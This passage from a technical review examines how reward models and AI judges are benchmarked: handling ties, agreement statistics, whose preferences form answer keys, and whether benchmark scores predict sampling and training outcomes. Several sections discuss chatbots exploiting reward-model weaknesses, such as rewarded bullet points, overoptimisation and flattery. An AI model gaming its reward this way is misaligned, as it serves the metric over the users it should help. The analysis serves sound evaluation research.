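Another option is to keep the close pairs and allow "about the same" as an answer, but people differ a lot in how readily they use it. On MT-Bench, agreement between people falls from 81% to 63% when ties count as a third answer, although the agreement expected by chance also falls, from 50% to 33%.

Most of these disagreements are mild, with one person declaring a tie and the other picking a side. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, only one of them declared a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear choice. A tester should therefore report separately how often a model picks the opposite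 response and how often it misses a tie.

An ordinary reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so the tester has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. The tester should choose this threshold on separate data. Judges can declare ties but may do so too rarely. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called ties, and it named a winner in 42.6% of those pairs.

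### Several keys and the Ties subset

Some items have more than one good answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that several ratings of a response can be correct, depending on how the rater reads the instructions, and that the same problem occurs in pairwise comparisons. Accepting several answers as correct is a natural solution for items with more than two options, but it doesn't work for a pair, because every answer would then be right.

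The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 consists of questions with several equally correct answers. For example, a question about the colours of the rainbow has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Malik and colleagues combine two tests into a weighted score. The reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones.

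Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "blue" 2.2 and "brown" 1.9. It passes the first test because the lowest correct score, 2.2, is above the score for "brown". It fails the second because the correct answers differ by up to 0.8, while the gap between "blue" and "brown" is only 0.3. A chatbot trained with this reward model would gain more reward from switching from "blue" to "red" than from switching from "brown" to "blue".

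Coarse ratings cause many unwanted ties elsewhere, but they help here, because a judge that gives every correct colour 10 and every wrong one 2 passes both tests. The score also depends on the starting model. With the same training data, reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the version of Llama without chat training scored 87.6, 76.4 and 54.1 on Ties, respectively.

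Malik and colleagues treat all correct answers as equal, though people might well have a favourite among the colours. The subset therefore tests whether a reward model avoids arbitrary preferences among them, not whether it can predict when people are indifferent.

### Scoring against vote shares

If enough people judge each pair, the tester can keep the votes and ask the model to predict them. When 60% of people prefer A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 should score better than one that gives it 0.95, even though both choose A. One suitable penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each person's choice. It averages 0.67 for the first model and 1.23 for the second, and predicting the true share gives the lowest possible average.

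*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies this approach to training by using the full distribution of human judgements as the judge's target. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts both an average score and how much people's scores vary. On MultiPref, it predicted individual annotators' choices with 66.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 66.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but it was better at spotting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one on which people agreed, it identified the divisive one 62% of the time. Choosing by the size of the ordinary model's score gap was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

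The main drawback is the number of votes needed. With five people voting on each pair, an observed share of 60% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is too large to tell a close pair from a clear one. Averaging over many pairs helps to compare models, but not to label a single item.

A cheaper method is to compare how often people and the model use each grade across all pairs. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) does this for code preferences, and avoids a single correct label because the preferences are subjective. But a model could use each grade as often as people do and still assign the grades to the wrong pairs, so this method also needs a measure for individual pairs.

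### Chance-corrected agreement

Agreement rates are hard to compare when some answers are more common than others. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs, each consisting of a response from an old chatbot and one from a new chatbot:

| | Second person prefers new | Second person prefers old |
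|---|---|---|
| **First person prefers new** | 50 | 15 |
| **First person prefers old** | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 70 pairs. Each prefers the new chatbot 65% of the time, so two people choosing independently at those rates would agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.34$$

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. Two answers drawn at random from all 200, of which 130 are for the new chatbot and 70 for the old one, would differ 45.7% of the time. The two people actually disagree on 30% of pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457, also about 0.34. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of annotators, even if each judged only some of the pairs.

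If the table instead recorded "first response" and "second response" in shuffled order, the two answers would be equally common, so chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would rise to 0.40 for the same judgements. With two equally common answers, kappa is the same as the correction for guessing. This matches the research reports, since 71.4% agreement gives the reported kappa of 0.428.

Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, is usually the appropriate measure of agreement for graded preferences. But if two people each find a different response slightly better, their ratings are close on the scale and still produce opposite answer keys. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when there are many disagreements about the key.

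Filtering also raises the coefficient. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues' filtering raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, partly because the filter selects for agreement. The 0.890 reported for the later HelpSteer3-Preference data is hard to compare with an unfiltered figure such as MultiPref's 0.268.

### Whose preference is the key?

Which response wins a majority depends on who votes. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two of each judged every pair. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

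Some of these reversals would occur even if the groups had identical tastes. If a single population split 80-20 on every pair and nobody declared a tie, two random groups of two people would choose opposite winners on 11% of the pairs where both groups were unanimous. Showing that experts and crowdworkers really differ would require comparing their reversal rate with the rate between two groups of the same kind. Jha also found that three judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, and couldn't explain why. A judge's reported agreement with humans may therefore depend on which annotators the developer hired.

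There are good reasons to use the majority's choice anyway. A chatbot that knows nothing about its user has to give everyone the same response, and when there are two to choose from, the majority's favourite satisfies the most people. An answer key based on the majority's choice also needs fewer judgements than separate keys for each group, and it may be good enough for ranking chatbots. Switching from expert to crowd labels left Jha's ranking of six models unchanged, although he estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would move in a ranking of ten.

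Majority keys can hide a group whose preferences a model always gets wrong, which is the argument for separate keys. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. A reward model that always favours the short answer scores 100% on majority keys but is wrong every time for the 30%. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that describing the target group in the prompt wasn't enough to fix this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should choose annotators who reflect the diversity of the people the model will serve.

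Separate keys are fair only if the model can tell whose preference to predict. Otherwise, no model can satisfy both groups in the example, and the best average over all users remains 70%. Zhou and Li provide this information by writing each preference into the prompt. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judges received details that participants had supplied about themselves, but a judge without further training predicted only 59.6% of those participants' clear preferences. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. By the earlier calculation, the retest figure of 73.9% suggests that the highest score a model can reach is between 74% and 85%, though this estimate is very rough because only 46 preferences were retested.

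Personal keys don't settle which preferences a chatbot should follow. Some users would prefer a response that flatters them or confirms a false belief. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset meant to capture more varied preferences, says that chatbots shouldn't necessarily cater to all of them. Malik and colleagues avoided part of the problem in RewardBench 2 by leaving subjective matters and ambiguous requests out of the Safety domain.

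Developers can postpone the choice between majority and separate keys if they keep each annotator's judgement and some record of who made it. Many datasets don't allow this. Jha couldn't use the public version of HelpSteer2 because it contains only combined ratings. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, identifies its participants, but each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judged the same responses.

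## Whether scores on such items predict agreement with people and results in use

A developer may want a reward model's score to predict whether it will agree with people on new pairs, pick good responses in best-of-N sampling, or train a better chatbot. A model that does well at one of these won't necessarily do well at the others. When Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models in both sampling and training, the one that did best in sampling was the third worst for training.

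### Agreement with people on new pairs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 16,038 pairs of responses by 20 chatbots, taken from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and an automatic check marks each response as right or wrong.

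A panel of AI judges matched 68.6% of the human votes, excluding ties, and the best reward model matched 66.6%. These are 2024 models, but users also disagree with each other, so even a person would match well under 100% of the votes.

An evaluator that often disagrees with individual votes can still rank chatbots well. The judges Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 65.3% and 65.7% of the votes, but their rankings of the 20 chatbots had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.97 with the users' ranking, where 1 means the same order. Random errors cancel out over many votes, but a steady preference for one chatbot's style does not. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests accuracy for uses that rank individual responses, such as training, and rank correlation for comparing chatbots.

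RewardBench 2 takes its answer keys from correctness checks, so it's an open question whether its scores predict agreement with people. Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on several benchmarks and correlated the scores. Three of the models were deliberately made bad by training them on flipped labels. The last column of the table leaves out these three and is calculated from the published scores.

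| Correlation of RewardBench 2 with | All 17 reward models | Without the three bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The bad models inflate the correlations because two of them take the last two places on every benchmark. The worst scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2 and 36.2% on the human votes. Among the 14 ordinary models, the kind a developer would choose between, the correlation with human votes is much weaker and is uncertain (95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8).

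Stronger and newer judges show the same pattern. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose judges on PPE's human votes and on RewardBench 2, whose four-option items it split into three pairs each. The two scores correlate at about 0.6 across all 11 judges, but at about −0.1 without the two smallest models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro got 92.0% of the RewardBench 2 pairs right and matched 62.7% of the human votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.1% and 69.8%. Correctness items can separate weak judges from strong ones, but they seem to help little in predicting which strong judge agrees best with Chatbot Arena's users.

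### Success in best-of-N sampling

The best evidence that RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use comes from a test of choosing among sampled responses. Malik and colleagues had a chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The average benchmark result of the picked responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's RewardBench 2 score. The Factuality items were the best predictor. The Math items predicted results in mathematics and programming particularly well, while the Focus and Ties items were less informative.

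Most of the seven benchmarks test mathematics, facts, code or other subjects with checkable answers. Only one, AlpacaEval 2, relies on a judge's preferences. The 0.87 therefore mainly shows that items about correctness predict how well a reward model finds correct answers.

Malik and colleagues found that the choice of reward model made less difference with stronger chatbots, because more of the 16 responses were already correct. They settled on a weaker chatbot to get a clearer signal. A developer who samples from a strong chatbot may therefore gain very little from a reward model that scores a few points higher on the benchmark.

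Among the 14 ordinary reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the sampling results is 0.65. It is 0.88 for PPE's human votes, which are plain pairs, and 0.81 for RM-Bench, also a pairwise test, but only 0.43 for the original RewardBench. With so few models, most of them closely related, these figures can't establish which benchmark is best. But they don't support the idea that a four-option test must predict sampling better than a pairwise one.

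### Quality of a chatbot trained with the reward model

The results of training are harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used each of the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. They measured the chatbot's average score over nine benchmarks, which was 54.1 before this training. The table shows five of the reward models.

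| Starting model and training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, both mixes | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu mix | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama, both mixes | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, Skywork mix | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Nine reward models built from Tulu models and trained on prompts like those used in PPO scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The chatbots they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a fairly low threshold, reward models with higher benchmark scores did not produce visibly better chatbots.

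The three reward models built from Llama had the highest RewardBench 2 scores, but the chatbots trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot being trained. The gap remained when they changed the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse than the first nine. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own chatbot's model family, instead of using the finished reward model.

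The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three bad ones. Neither figure describes the benchmark in general. The positive correlation reflects those three models, which nobody would use, and the negative one reflects five mismatched models that happened to have high scores.

These results come from benchmarks, whereas Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained chatbots. They had nine well-known reward models each score 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a randomly picked response as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They put the nine resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena under neutral names, together with three unmodified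 Llama models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

The best chatbot, trained with Athene-RM-70B, reached a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against the original. Four of the nine chatbots rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. One of them was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

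Pair accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit any weak area of its reward model. Accuracy on the correctness sets predicted the ratings less well. How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots barely predicted them, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

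With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, and the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true relationship. They acknowledge that the study covers only one chatbot and one training method. It is still the most direct evidence that pairs labelled by people can predict what people will think of a trained chatbot.

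### Why equally accurate reward models can train different chatbots

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasons, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The judges' pair accuracies were within 0.7 points on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained the same small chatbot with rewards from each judge. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot kept improving only with Qwen3-14B, and its benchmark results collapsed with RRM-32B.

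A judge can choose the right response for the wrong reason. In an example from the paper, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. A judge that prefers the first because of its bullet points gets the item right, but a chatbot trained with that judge may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On pairs from HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't fit, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

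A score that counted only correct choices with sound reasons correlated with the training results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. This difference is probably overstated. The study used only a handful of judges, and on HelpSteer3 their accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with the training results. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them.

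*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models from Nvidia, reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chatbot. It also reports a similar problem with length. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the chatbot's responses longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave better results.

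Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what should happen if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose its score is the true quality of a response plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting responses with high scores then also selects lucky errors, so only part of the gain in score is real. Their equations reduce to a simple formula for that part, where a is pair accuracy and the angle is in radians:

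$$\text{real share of the gain} = \cos^2(\pi a)$$

When a reward model selects a chatbot's responses, the share of the gain in score that reflects better true quality depends on the model's accuracy. It is about a tenth at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. For example, if responses selected by a model with 75% accuracy score 2 points higher, their true quality should have risen by 1 point.

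Under this formula, two reward models with the same accuracy would always be equally useful. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, some pairs of reward models with similar accuracy gave quite different results. With some reward models, true quality eventually fell as selection became stricter. A systematic error can cause this decline, but independent noise can't. For example, if a reward model overrates bullet points, stricter selection yields more responses full of them.

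Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure the size of score differences, which also matters. In a 2025 paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues show that a chatbot learns slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses it tends to write. Suppose a chatbot writes three responses equally often, listed here from worst to best. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks all three pairs correctly. Another that scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 gets one pair wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push away from a response is proportional to how far its score falls below the average, so the second reward model pushes the chatbot away from the worst response about 43 times as hard.

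Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example. It wouldn't help if a reward model clearly separates good and bad responses in general but not those a particular chatbot writes. The best reward model for one chatbot may therefore be a poor choice for another, however accurate it is. Razin and colleagues' result might explain part of the mismatch Malik and colleagues found, but their experiments did not test this.

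Benchmark scores seem to predict results in use better when answers can be checked. *PRIME* (2026) tests verifiers, models that check solutions in mathematics and engineering. A verifier's accuracy accounted for 92% to 94% of the variation in how well the chatbots trained with it performed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two other benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But the published correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked, and with six a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

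### Do more options predict better?

Several benchmarks with more than two options predict results in use better than the original RewardBench does, but they usually differ from it in other ways too. RewardBench 2 has new prompts and domains. RewardMATH sets one correct solution against nine wrong ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced it, reports that its scores correlate strongly with results in use, while RewardBench scores correlate weakly. But the paper also stresses that correct and wrong solutions should look alike, which they often don't in RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues compared the pairs and the longer lists in RMB as predictors and reported a positive correlation with results in use. However, the pairs and the lists are separate sets of items, and GPT-4's ratings determined the answer key in both.

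*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest of any study to isolating the effect of the number of options. It tests 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems and compares test designs that use the same problems and correct solutions but different numbers of wrong solutions.

The outcome to be predicted is the degree of overoptimisation. A chatbot writes 1,024 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picks its favourite from larger and larger samples. The score of the favourite always rises, but its chance of being correct may level off or fall. If f is the curve for the true result and g the curve for the reward model's score, the degree of overoptimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under f:

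$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x measures how strong the selection is. A value near 0 means the reward model's scores track real improvement. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that each test design accounts for, with solutions written by two chatbots.

| Wrong solutions per item | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
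| 1, from a random model | Pair accuracy | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 3, from random models | Key must beat all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 9, from random models | Key must beat all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 9, from random models | Average of the nine pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 versions of one GPT-4o solution | Key must beat all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1, from GPT-4 without chat training | Pair accuracy | 0.18 | 0.12 |

More options helped, but mainly because the scoring was stricter. With the same nine wrong solutions, averaging the pairs was only slightly better than using a single pair, while requiring the correct solution to beat all nine was clearly better. This makes sense because, when a reward model picks from hundreds of solutions, one wrong solution with a very high score is enough to spoil the result. That solution would make the model fail a ten-option item, but with averaged pairs the model would get only one pair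 in nine wrong.

The source of the wrong solutions mattered far more than their number. Scores predicted almost nothing when the wrong solutions were three stylistic variants of one solution, or when the only wrong solution came from a GPT-4 model without chat training. The correct solutions mattered too. Human-written ones averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, and r² was below 0.3 in every pairwise design that used the human-written ones. A benchmark builder with a limited budget should probably look for varied, realistic wrong solutions before adding more of them.

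These figures are uncertain because there are only 14 reward models. The 95% interval around 0.60, for instance, runs from about 0.17 to 0.86. The differences between designs are more reliable, because every design uses the same reward models and the four designs with wrong solutions from random models rank in the same order for both chatbots. The study covers only mathematics, where correctness rather than human preference determines the key. Its outcome also resembles the test, since both involve picking a correct solution to a problem from the same set.

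Kim and colleagues found that the design that best predicts γ isn't necessarily the best at predicting training results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83. They recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a guide rather than as the goal of a benchmark.

Wen and colleagues also varied the number of responses while keeping the prompts fixed, and found a much smaller effect. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model in turn stood in for human preference while the other nine were tested. They measured the share of the possible improvement that a chatbot achieved when trained with the tested model. If training with the stand-in would raise the chatbot's score from 1 to 3, and training with the tested model raised it to 2, the share is 0.5.

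On the original RewardBench pairs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N sampling and 0.64 with that of PPO. Wen and colleagues then built new test sets with either two or five responses per prompt. Using five responses, with the score averaged over all ten pairs, raised the rank correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. A score based only on the response the reward model ranked first did about equally well, at 0.650 and 0.675.

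Stricter scoring helped in Kim and colleagues' study but made no difference in Wen and colleagues'. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in how noisy their labels were, so almost any measure would put them in a similar order. Kim and colleagues used reward models from many developers, which probably have different weaknesses.

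Labelling five responses also takes more work than labelling two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the total number of responses, using fewer prompts with more responses each generally worked better. When they fixed the number of pairwise judgements, longer lists still helped predict sampling results, though the benefit soon faded. Longer lists had no clear advantage for predicting PPO results.

How well accuracy predicted results also depended on which responses the test compared. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted sampling results, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response best predicted PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the chatbot further, so the reward model has to judge better responses. The subject of the prompts mattered mostly for sampling. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with sampling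 results in mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat prompts.

For PPE's correctness sets, Frick and colleagues tested reward models on pairs and on picking a correct answer from up to 32 responses, drawing both tests from the same lists of 32. Pair accuracy correlated more strongly with users' ratings of the trained chatbots, so more options do not always predict better. They suggest that measures of picking from many may matter less for DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, than for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

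These three studies support using more options per item when the reward model will be used to pick from many responses, but there is little evidence that more options help when it will be used for training. None of the studies took its answer keys from human preferences, so the advantage of more options remains untested for items built from those preferences.

### Testing on the pairs where reward models disagree

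Choosing the pairs more carefully also makes a test more informative. Two good reward models agree on most pairs, and those pairs can't show which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore search for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most.

They collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had ten reward models score them all. Because each model uses its own scale, they rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. If model A scores the first response in a pair 0.5 above the second and model B scores it 0.3 below, their disagreement is 0.8. For each of the 45 possible pairings of models, they kept the ten response pairs with the largest disagreements, which gave 450 pairs instead of the 10,000 available. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better, and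 they used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the wins into a ranking. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude's choice matched the majority choice of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

The ranking differed sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest RewardBench 2 score, came last and matched Claude on only 24.9% of its contested pairs. An older model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came first with 91.6%. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well the Llama model handles unfamiliar cases. The ranking changed little across five repetitions with different prompts and chatbots, whereas randomly chosen pairs gave unstable results.

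The rescaling could bias even a stable ranking. If a reward model gives a few responses extreme scores, rescaling shrinks the gaps between its other scores. The largest disagreements will then mostly be pairs where the other model's scores are far apart. Since models are more often right when the gap between their scores is large, the model with the compressed scores would tend to lose even if both models had the same overall accuracy.

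The contested pairs may also be useful for training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, which raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%, although its Focus and Safety scores fell. They did not test whether a reward model's rank in the contest predicts how well it works in sampling or in training a chatbot.
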